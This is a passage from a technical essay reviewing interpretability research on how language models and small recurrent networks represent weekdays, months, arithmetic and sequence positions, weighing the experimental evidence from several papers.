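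In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing only the five directions of greatest variation, but that comparison is uneven because the five-direction replacement left the rest of the activation in place, where traces of Monday could still interfere.

In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer led the old one by 2.58 logits on average, and a lead of that size makes one answer about 13 times as probable as the other. With the plane from the sparse autoencoder, the lead was 2.01. This effect is slightly weaker but in some ways better evidence, because the autoencoder had learned its plane from general text and not from the weekday questions. The same plane also worked in layer 6, with a lead of 2.32, while the circle fitted to the questions in layer 8 had practically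 no effect there.

Engels and colleagues conclude that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". I think the experiment supports a narrower claim, because it changes only the input to the calculation. If the model read "Thursday" off the circle, converted it into a number and added 2, the swap would change the answer exactly as it would if the model rotated the point by two places. The swap does show that later layers can use the circle to identify which day the question is about.

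The effect of the swap fades around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt. The model predicts the next word from the activation at this token, so one would expect to find the calculation there. Engels and colleagues looked for the answer there but found no circle in the main directions of variation. After they subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or on the interval alone, the remainder in layer 25 of Mistral formed a very clear circle of answers.

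They tentatively suggested that the model might use something like the clock or pizza algorithm in its late layers. But if a model represents weekdays on a circle, its answers should lie on a circle however it computed them.

### The number behind the month

Feucht and colleagues looked for the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B, a successor to the Llama model above. Each of its 32 layers has an attention step followed by a block of units that has the same role as the ReLU layer in the small networks. They gave the model questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, along with plain sums such as "6+8=" for comparison.

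Interchange interventions show that the calculation happens in the units of layer 18, at the last token. Just before these units, swapping the part of the activation that holds the starting month gave the predicted answer in 93 percent of test cases, and swapping the part that holds the interval did so in 98 percent. Just after them, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 points lower, but a new part of the activation held the answer, and swapping that part worked in 85 percent of cases. The same change happens at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

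The circle of answers is not there yet. The researchers searched the last token for it and found it reliably only in layers 22 to 25. On its own, this is weak evidence, because they searched within the five main directions of variation, and Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral that the inputs can hide a circle of answers in those directions.

The stronger evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. If the model treats "six months after August" as 6 + 8, layer 18 should hold the number 14. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from such a month question into an unrelated sum. The model never answered with a month, and in over 60 percent of cases it gave the number that the month question implied, here 14, or that number plus 100.

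Two questions can both have the answer "September" when the answer is month 9 for one and month 21 for the other. These are the same point on a circle of twelve months, but the transferred activations produced 9 for one question and 21 for the other, so layer 18 must contain more than a position in the year.

The reverse transfer also worked. An activation from "6+8=" made the model answer month questions with "February". Across month questions, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy, and it was at least 40 percent for all three calendar tasks.

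The transfers also show where some of the model's mistakes occur. The model often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the researchers moved activations from month questions it had answered incorrectly into plain sums, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63 percent of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

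Its errors fit this account. With intervals of up to two years, it answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55 percent when the total was higher. A rotation has no beginning or end, so going past December shouldn't make it less accurate. Longer intervals may explain part of the drop, but even with intervals of at most twelve months, accuracy beyond December works out to only about two thirds. I think this is weak evidence, because Llama 3 8B made just one mistake in 144 month questions, more than half of which go past December. The results may differ because of the model or the wording of the prompt.

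The evidence for weekdays is less clear. When Feucht and colleagues put activations from weekday questions into sums, the results were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were number 5. But the steering experiments worked best when Saturday was counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The units that do the addition still matter for weekdays, though.

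### Twenty-eight units that add

The researchers found those units by searching layer 18 for ones that write mainly into the part of the activation that holds the answer. They picked a threshold by eye, and 28 units, about 0.2 percent of the layer, passed it for plain addition. All the units that passed it for the calendar tasks were among these 28, except one for hours.

They then measured accuracy with the 28 units switched off, and with every other unit in layer 18 switched off instead. The calendar figures here are for intervals of up to one cycle:

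| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The fourth column shows that 28 units account for most of what layer 18 contributes, but this doesn't mean that they can add by themselves, because all the other layers stayed intact. The remaining loss in addition comes mostly from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some units needed for those sums.

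As the total increases, each unit's activity rises and falls with a fixed period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None has a period of 12 or 7. Units with the same period write into the same plane, where their contributions add up to an arrow that points to the total's place on a circle of that period.

The units in this model can multiply, which a single ReLU unit can't. Leaving out constants, each one adds

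SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

to the activation, where h is the incoming activation, g and u are two directions that the unit reads from, d is the direction it writes to, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. One unit with period 5 responds through g when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and through u when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 on division by five. Their product therefore picks out cases such as six hours after 15:00, where the total, 21, also leaves 1.

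In 17 of the 28 units on the hours task, one direction responds mostly to the starting hour and the other mostly to the interval. The clock algorithm needs products of such responses, which the pizza algorithm avoids. But on plain sums, both directions in every unit respond to both numbers, and Feucht and colleagues don't claim that the units carry out the clock's formulas.

The table below gives the angles of three totals on each circle. For comparison, the last row shows a circle of twelve months, which the addition units don't use.

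| Period | 14 | 26 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 288° | 72° | 288° |
| 10 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 20 | 252° | 108° | 252° |
| 50 | 101° | 187° | 101° |
| 100 | 50° | 94° | 50° |
| 12 (not used) | 60° | 60° | 180° |

The totals 14 and 26 both correspond to February, so a circle of months would put them at the same point, but five of the six decimal circles keep them apart. The totals 14 and 114 coincide on all six circles because every period divides 100, which explains why the transferred activations sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never has to represent hundreds when it reasons about the calendar, so the transferred activation would not specify the hundreds digit.

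The small circles make the answer more precise. Two of the 28 units have period 2 and distinguish even totals from odd ones. Switching off just these two moved probability from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

### What the two sets of experiments show together

The two papers can both be right. In the early layers, the circle can represent the month the question starts from. The addition at layer 18 uses a number instead, and the answer returns to the circle of months only some layers later. On this account, the model uses the circle to identify the starting month and the answer, but not to count from one to the other.

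This account combines evidence from different models. Engels and colleagues intervened in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and nobody has shown that Mistral adds in the same way. The account also covers only questions that count forward. Models might handle "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September" differently. Finally, the account does not yet explain how a point on the circle of months becomes the number 8, or how 14 becomes February.

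### Where the decimal periods come from

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also found decimal circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B for the numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number's code as a *helix* that combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a line along which the number increases. When they put a fitted helix for the first number into GPT-J, it restored most of the right answer's logit (7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the original activation). The circles alone restored 6.8, so the line added little.

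"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that three language models add with the clock algorithm. In its experiments, layers of GPT-J turned helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, but the paper could not isolate the multiplication that would confirm the algorithm. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, which the paper suggests may be due to Llama's multiplying units.

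The periods appear to come from the way people write numbers, so they would probably be different if people counted in twelves. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained language model examined, including simple word-vector models. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

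However, a wave in the embeddings is a weaker finding than a usable circle. It shows that numbers ending in the same digit differ on average from other numbers, but the groups can overlap too much to tell apart. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent network) on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10, yet a linear probe could not read the last digit from its embeddings at all. For the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

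They also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies. The transformer still developed the waves, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. So the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce the waves, but separating the digits requires information about which words and numbers occur together.

Circles can also form in networks trained only on addition, and Fu and colleagues found that this depends on how numbers are split into tokens. If long numbers are split into blocks of three digits, each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000 (apart from a possible carry), and circles form. If every number is a single token, whether they form depends on details of the training method.

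The Llama results therefore give some support to each side of the main question. Llama still adds using angles, and researchers can shift its answer by moving points on the decimal circles, as the geometric reading predicts. But which circles the model has depends on decimal notation, a human system of symbols. A point on the circle of period 10 identifies a number's last digit, and a point on the circle of period 100 identifies its last two digits.

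The notation determines the sizes of the circles, but the model doesn't necessarily add column by column with a carry, as people do on paper. On the circle of period 100, for example, 27 is at 97.2° and 35 is at 126°. These angles add up to 223.2°, the position of 62, without a carry.

The transfers between tasks support the realization reading. The same state can stand for the total of 6 + 8 or for six months after August, and the later layers turn it into "14" or "February" depending on the question, much as a program can pass one stored number to different routines. The comparison is only approximate so far, because many transfers fail and Feucht and colleagues left the step where a program would apply a rule such as "subtract 12" for future work.

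## Does the circle of weekdays mean anything between the days?

On an evenly spaced circle, the seven days lie about 51 degrees apart, and any smooth loop through them also passes through points that belong to no day. If the circle is a continuous code, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent something in between, such as late Monday evening or uncertainty about which of the two days is meant. Ordinary text should sometimes produce activations at such points, and later layers should respond to them as in-between values. If the code is instead seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, the points between them need not mean anything, and the network need not use them.

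Swapping one day for another can't show whether points between the days mean anything, because each swap ends on a named day. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral 7B to points across the disc, at 100 angles and up to twice the circle's radius, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. But they recorded only the highest-scoring answer, which is one of the seven days wherever the point lies.

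### The case for a continuous ring

In the circles that Engels and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders, the days were at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To test whether activations could fall between the days, they gave Mistral short texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activations from layer 30 in the plane of the weekdays. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. A continuous code for time would produce this pattern, but the plot doesn't show whether the model uses the shift, or whether phrases unrelated to time would also cause it.

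The case for continuity also rests on a paper by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points, and joined these with a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve built from pieces that passes through every point. The curve between the seven averages therefore comes from the spline formula, not from the model.

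They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities of the seven days and of all other words combined, took square roots and fitted another spline. The distance between two outputs p and q is

d(p, q) = √(½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that have nothing in common. If the model always gave a single day all the probability, any two of the seven outputs would be at distance 1, and they would form a simplex. They form a loop because the leftover probability goes mostly to neighbouring days.

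Distances along the two curves have a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays. The comparison includes extra points between the days, but those points come from the two splines, so they aren't evidence about what lies there. If both loops pass through the days in calendar order at fairly even steps, the distance between two days along either loop is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. The correlation will then be high whatever the model does between the days.

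Wurgaft and colleagues' steering experiment is more informative, because it feeds the in-between points to the model. They moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The outputs also stayed closer to the output curve, with a total distance of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for the straight line. (The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the straight-line method replaced the whole activation, while the other replaced only its 64 main directions of variation.)

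So at layer 28, a point between Monday and Tuesday divides the probability between those two answers. It is less clear whether the model reaches such a state by itself. Goodfire's *manifold steering*, a web page about this work, describes the model's ordinary outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle.

### Steps between the days

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, built their ring in the same way but steered much earlier, at layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." For a sentence about day s, they replaced the activation a at the weekday's token with

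x = a + σ(u) − c,

where c is the average activation for day s and σ(u) is the point at position u on the ring. They then moved u round the ring at constant speed and measured what changed at the end of the sentence.

The output changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing quickly between two days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The steps from steering at layer 2 became steeper from layer to layer, so they develop inside the network and don't arise only when it scores the next word.

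Gupta and colleagues also measured the model's sensitivity at each point, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. They did this because Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes affect it a lot. These regions were clearer in larger models and after more training. If a model's usual activations tend to lie in such regions, low sensitivity is a sign that a point is normal for the model.

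On a map of the disc, sensitivity had seven low areas, one at each day, and these continued outward beyond the ring like spokes. The size of the effect depends on the model and on the direction of the tiny change. This table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
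| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The steps along the ring are large in Llama and Mistral. The evidence that the areas between the days are unstable in every direction is weaker, because the overall difference is 12 percent in Llama and practically zero in GPT-2 XL.

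### Looking for something between the days

Points between weekdays on the circle might represent times of day. If the angle encoded time evenly, the hours of one day would spread over about 51 degrees, up to 26 on either side of the day's centre. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and found that early hours turned the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays, along a direction almost at right angles to it.

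To test whether the small shift matters, the researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the model's predicted hour. Moving the activation for Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, though it should have changed considerably if the ring encoded time. A move of the same length off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model does carry information about the time at the weekday's token, but apparently not in the position on the ring.

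Another candidate is uncertainty between two days, which would fit the divided probabilities that Wurgaft and colleagues saw. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels from "always" for one day to "always" for the other, and read the activation at the full stop. As the wording became more balanced, the activation moved towards the centre without turning towards the other day. At an even split, it was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the prompt named one day with certainty. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lay along the spoke from the centre to that day.

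This differs from what a plain average of two days would give. On an evenly spaced circle, the midpoint of two days lies at an angle halfway between them and is closer to the centre than they are, by 10 percent for neighbouring days, 38 percent for days two apart and 78 percent for days three apart. In the experiment, days two or three apart formed two clusters with no continuous band between them. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

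These prompts test only the two candidates the researchers thought of. To search more broadly, they took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web text, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were scattered by a typical distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so at first sight they seem to fill the gaps between days.

Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. When the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters appeared. Subtracting the average removes a shift that all seven days share but not a rotation of the whole ring, so a context that turned every day towards the next one would still have been visible. Even if all of the remaining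 scatter ran along the ring, it would amount to about 13 degrees, a quarter of the way to the next day.

For weekdays, these results favour the realization reading, in which the model holds seven states that function as symbols. Their circular arrangement can still matter, since leftover probability goes mostly to neighbouring days. But the results give no reason to think that every point on the circle is a value the model can represent.

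### How strong are the objections?

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth steering results to the choice of layer. After layer 28, little computation remains, so a gradual change in the activation passes almost directly into the scores for the next word. They repeated their measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions and again found steps when they steered the weekday's token at layer 2 and a smooth change when they steered the last token at layer 28.

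However, these two interventions differ in what they change as well as in depth. The early one changes the day that the question starts from, and the late one changes the answer. Nobody can steer the answer at layer 2, because the last token doesn't hold it yet. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer for a related reason, to make sure that the model had finished computing the geometry. At layer 2, the activation is probably still close to the embedding of the weekday's token. The model only receives seven of these embeddings, so seven stable regions there would not be surprising. The early steps therefore don't prove that every later stage is discrete, though the smooth response doesn't establish a continuous code either. The time-of-day test avoids this problem because the researchers steered at every layer from 2 to 28.

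The seven weekday words among the possible outputs account for only part of the steps. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these words from the output, the overall changes became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of other words, and the words that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

A more serious doubt is whether low sensitivity shows that an activation is normal. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from a sparse autoencoder's directions can do well on one sensitivity test but, on another, lack the stable regions found around real activations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what causes stable regions and how reliably low sensitivity identifies normal activations.

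Steps may not be specific to discrete concepts either. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes how moving gradually from one input sequence to another can have little effect for most of the way and then a large effect all at once. If this is common, a step between Monday and Tuesday is evidence more about how transformers handle blended activations than about weekdays. The time-of-day and natural-text results are better evidence that the ring is empty between the days, because they don't depend on sensitivity.

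### Would colours or numbers behave differently?

Weekdays are an easy case for the discrete view because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave concepts such as colour to future work. A comparable experiment on a continuous concept would fit the curve with some values left out, then check whether text about those values produces activations on the missing part of the curve. It would also steer activations early enough that many layers remain, then check whether the output takes in-between values and whether sensitivity stays even along the steering path.

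The closest match comes from *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about a hundred numbers its predictions approached the same distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations formed a smooth curve. Here the in-between values correspond to real inputs, since a list can have a mean of 350 as easily as 300. The researchers could also build a linear probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, without training it on any examples.

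Sarfati and colleagues then steered from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the curve, the output was still close to a bell curve, with a mean of 500 and the original width. Steering along a straight line gave a much wider distribution. So points on the curve between the fitted averages also produced the right output. But the researchers steered in the last layer, where the objection about late steering is even stronger.

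Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a continuous case, a small network that predicts video frames of a car climbing a hill. They again report a correlation of 0.99 between the activation curve and the output curve, but here they computed the "output" from the activation's own distances to the average activation for each position, so a close match was almost guaranteed. The predicted images are better evidence. Along the curve, they showed the car moving steadily uphill, while along a straight line the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

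For colour, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports that activations in models that process both images and text changed in a way "consistent with continuity" as an image went from yellow through orange to red. Training on language could instead have led the models to sort the shades into a few named colours. But the paper tested only 11 images per sequence, and it measured the activations without steering them.

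*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering experiment that could be extended into the full test. It uses about 900 prompts that each contain the numerical code of a colour, groups the activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B by hue, and steers from one group's average to the next. Repeating this at an early layer and measuring sensitivity along the path would make it directly comparable to the weekday experiment. Dips in sensitivity at red, yellow and green would suggest that the model divides even a continuous range into separate states, perhaps matching the colour words. If sensitivity stayed even, it would be more likely that the seven spokes appear because there are only seven days.

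## How do recurrent networks store a sequence by magnitude?

Some small recurrent networks store each token in a sequence as a vector whose direction identifies the token and whose length gives its position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) call this an onion representation because the network peels off earlier tokens to reach later ones.

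A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single activation, its *state*, after each one. Unlike a transformer, it can't access earlier tokens through attention, so its only record of them is the state.

### The repeat task and the gated recurrent unit

In the repeat task, the network reads one to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, then a start signal, and must reproduce the tokens in order. At each step of its answer, it receives its previous output as input. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 values on a million such sequences, with five runs for each size. On new sequences, networks with 48 values were right 95 percent of the time, those with 64 values 97 percent, and larger ones almost always.

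The networks were *gated recurrent units*, or GRUs, which update their state by the formula

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The candidate uₜ is new content that the network computes from the current token and the old state. The *update gate* zₜ, which also depends on both, is a list of values between 0 and 1. Where the gate is near 1, new content replaces the old, and where it is near 0, the old content stays almost unchanged.

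Suppose the candidate depends only on the current token. With gates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for three tokens, the first token enters at full strength and the later updates shrink it to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The second is scaled to 0.099 and the third to 0.01. A constant gate of 0.5 would leave the three tokens at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the newest would be the largest. To keep the oldest token largest, the gates have to close as the sequence goes on.

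Csordás and colleagues saw all the gates close gradually and together in a network whose state had 64 values, but sharply and at different times in one with 1,024. In the larger network, some entries of the state therefore freeze early and others late, so each position in the sequence has its own part of the state.

### Peeling off one token at a time

Take two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and store the sequence A B A at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The memory is

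1 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 1) + 0.01 · (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The token A occurs twice, so the network adds the same direction twice at different scales. To play the sequence back, it outputs the token with the largest share of the memory, receives that token as its next input and subtracts it at the right scale:

| Step | Memory | Output | Subtracted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.01, 0.1) | A | 1 · A |
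| 2 | (0.01, 0.1) | B | 0.1 · B |
| 3 | (0.01, 0) | A | 0.01 · A |

The sequence A A B would give (1.1, 0.01) instead. In each case, the digits of the first coordinate show where A occurs, and the digits of the second show where B occurs.

The network also has to keep track of the current scale, or it would subtract too much or too little. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that holds the scale in a separate number, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.4 with every token. At the start signal, this number switches to −1 and shrinks again at the same rate, so each token that comes back as input cancels its earlier contribution. They trained only the token embeddings and the output weights, and all five runs reached perfect accuracy.

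The factor has to be below 0.5 because the weights of repeated tokens add up. With a factor of 0.6, the three A's in B A A A would have a combined weight of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176. That is more than B's weight of 1, so the network would start with A. With a factor of 0.4, the combined weight of the later tokens stays below 0.67, however many there are.

### Three hypotheses about the memory

Before proposing the onion, Csordás and colleagues expected each position to have its own subspace, a set of directions in the state. They tested this with interchange interventions. To make the network output K L M N, for example, they took the state for X L Y N and replaced the supposed subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with those from K P M Q. Because the subspaces need not line up with single entries of the state, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to one position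 or to none, keeping the GRU fixed.

The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because it could look up the pair that begins with the current token and output the second token. This lookup is ambiguous when a token occurs twice in a sequence, so the network would need an additional mechanism.

For the onion hypothesis, the researchers changed the token at position j by adding a vector:

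h′ = h + s ⊙ (new token − old token), with s = gγʲ + βj + b.

The search learned a vector for every token and the four lists g, γ, β and b. The term with γ lets the scale shrink exponentially with position, while β adds a steady drift. All three tests counted an edit as successful only if the whole output sequence was right:

| Values in the state | Single positions | Pairs | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
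| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The paper's introduction includes the networks with 128 values among those that have a subspace for each position, but single-position swaps almost never worked in these networks.

The first and last columns are not quite comparable, because the single-position test changed about half of the tokens at once and the magnitude test changed only one. The pair test also changed one token at a time, and it is the more lenient of the two subspace tests, since any network that passes the single-position test should pass it too. It is therefore better to compare the onion's 87 percent with the pair test's 1 percent at size 64.

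As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1 instead of searching for their values, so the scale grew by one with each position. Accuracy reached only 21 percent. The edit's success therefore depends on using the right scale at each position, not just on the learned token vectors.

This test of magnitude is looser than its name suggests, because every entry of the state has its own g, γ, β and b. If some entries shrink faster than others, a token's vector changes direction as well as length from one position to the next. These separate parameters may also explain why magnitude edits work on large networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of fast and slow decay across entries can imitate gates that close at different times.

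### Why the memory needs feedback

The researchers also trained probes to read the whole sequence from the final state. They compared the ordinary networks with others that received only blank inputs while answering. These are the results for states with 64 values:

| Probe | Networks with feedback | Networks without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Small nonlinear network | 4% | 95% |
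| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

The onion probe picks the strongest token, subtracts it using the scale learned for its position, and repeats. It does about as well as a GRU that receives its own output, so the ordinary networks' states contain the whole sequence.

The example with A and B shows why a linear probe has trouble identifying, say, the second of three tokens. The first coordinate is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 if that token is B, and 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 if it is A. These two groups alternate along the number line, so no single threshold separates them. The second coordinate doesn't help, because the two coordinates always add up to 1.11. Position 2 takes three thresholds, position 3 takes seven and position 9 would take 511, which also makes the task hard for a small nonlinear probe. With feedback, one comparison per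 step is enough, because the earlier tokens have already been removed.

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion to a shortage of dimensions. They write that the network would need 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space to tell every token apart in every position, whereas the onion needs only 30. (Their settings of 30 symbols and nine positions give 270.) But the networks without feedback also had 64 dimensions and got practically every sequence right, slightly more than the onion networks did. Edits to their pair subspaces worked 95 percent of the time. Directions also don't each need their own dimension. If 30 tokens are placed on a circle, a linear readout can give the correct one the highest score, so nine separate planes, one per position, would be enough in exact arithmetic. That is 18 dimensions.

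Lack of room may therefore make a network more likely to use an onion without forcing it to. Feedback seems more necessary, since a GRU trained to decode the onion states without feedback reached only 25 percent accuracy.

### Does the onion refute the strong hypothesis?

Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, under which networks represent features only as directions. In an onion, lengthening a token's vector moves the token to an earlier position, whereas under the hypothesis it would make the token more strongly present. Positions also have no directions of their own, because all tokens share the same space.

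Still, part of the scheme is linear, because the memory is a weighted sum of token vectors. At size 64, adding a vector changes one token correctly 87 percent of the time, but a linear probe succeeds only 1 percent of the time. The strong hypothesis therefore fails because of how the network has to read its memory.

One exception is enough to refute the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about all networks. But most researchers who rely on the hypothesis care about large language models, and a defender could reply that onions occur only in tiny networks. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. The onion result covers the token at each position in the final state of a small GRU with feedback, on random sequences, and it would take a further experiment to show whether it holds for a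 transformer. Csordás and colleagues answer that large models may be under similar pressure, since they represent an enormous number of features in relatively few dimensions. That is a reason to look for onions in large models, but Csordás and colleagues did not test any.

They concede that an onion suits only a sequence the network reads out in order or in reverse. To get the seventh token, the network has to go through the first six. A language model often needs one particular earlier word, and attention lets it fetch that word directly, so it has less use for an onion. This limits how common onions are likely to be, but the GRU's memory is still nonlinear.

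Magnitude edits succeed 94 percent of the time on networks of size 1,024, even though every position in those networks has its own subspace. A successful magnitude edit is therefore not enough to show that a network uses an onion. The evidence for an onion is much stronger in the small networks, because subspace edits and linear probes both fail on them and the gates close together.

### A spiral in a network that repeats words

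The closest thing to a replication uses a different kind of recurrent network and real words. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a single LSTM with 128 units that repeats English words. Its tokens are 42 phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, and it was trained on the 30,000 most frequent English words.

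To isolate what each phoneme adds, the researchers subtracted the state before it from the state after it. The length of this difference fell with position, as in an onion representation. In untrained networks of the same design it stayed flat, so the decline comes from training. But the difference for a given phoneme pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones.

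Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a *spiral*, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and turns as its position advances. They edited single phonemes by adding vectors, as in the GRU experiments, and compared the schemes by how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence:

| Edit | One subspace per position | Subspaces for pairs | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to invented word | 0% | 17% | 63% | 72% |
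| Invented word to real word | 10% | 23% | 90% | 93% |

The spiral's advantage was largest from the fourth position on, where the shrinking scales lie close together. Extra flexibility can't explain this advantage, because the spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula. Adding rotation to a plain exponential decay raised accuracy from 64 to 72 percent.

Other results make the advantage look less decisive. When both the original and the target were real words, the onion reached 99.4 percent and the spiral 99.6 percent. On invented words, the onion formula did equally well without its exponential term, at about 66 percent, so the edits don't show that the scale has to fall exponentially. Accuracy also depended on whether the edited word sounded like English. It rose from 72 to 87 percent when the researchers left out targets with three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the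 training words. The repeat task could not have revealed this effect because its tokens are random.

Csordás and colleagues also found that single-position subspaces failed in their small GRUs. Momeni and colleagues caution that they have tested only one network, and that a network of a different size or design might not learn the same code.

They also looked for the pattern in the human brain, using recordings from 59 electrodes over the auditory cortex of nine patients listening to short sentences. The change in activity from one phoneme to the next became smaller as a word went on, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. This fits older theories of human memory in which earlier items in a list are more strongly active. But the result is a correlation, and nobody has shown that the brain reads positions from these magnitudes. There were also too few recordings to test for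 the rotation.

Other architectures can encode position differently. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined attention heads that write a token's position into a transformer's activations, and found that they wrote it as a smooth two-dimensional curve along fixed axes. The magnitude of what they wrote was only weakly correlated with position (at most 0.31).

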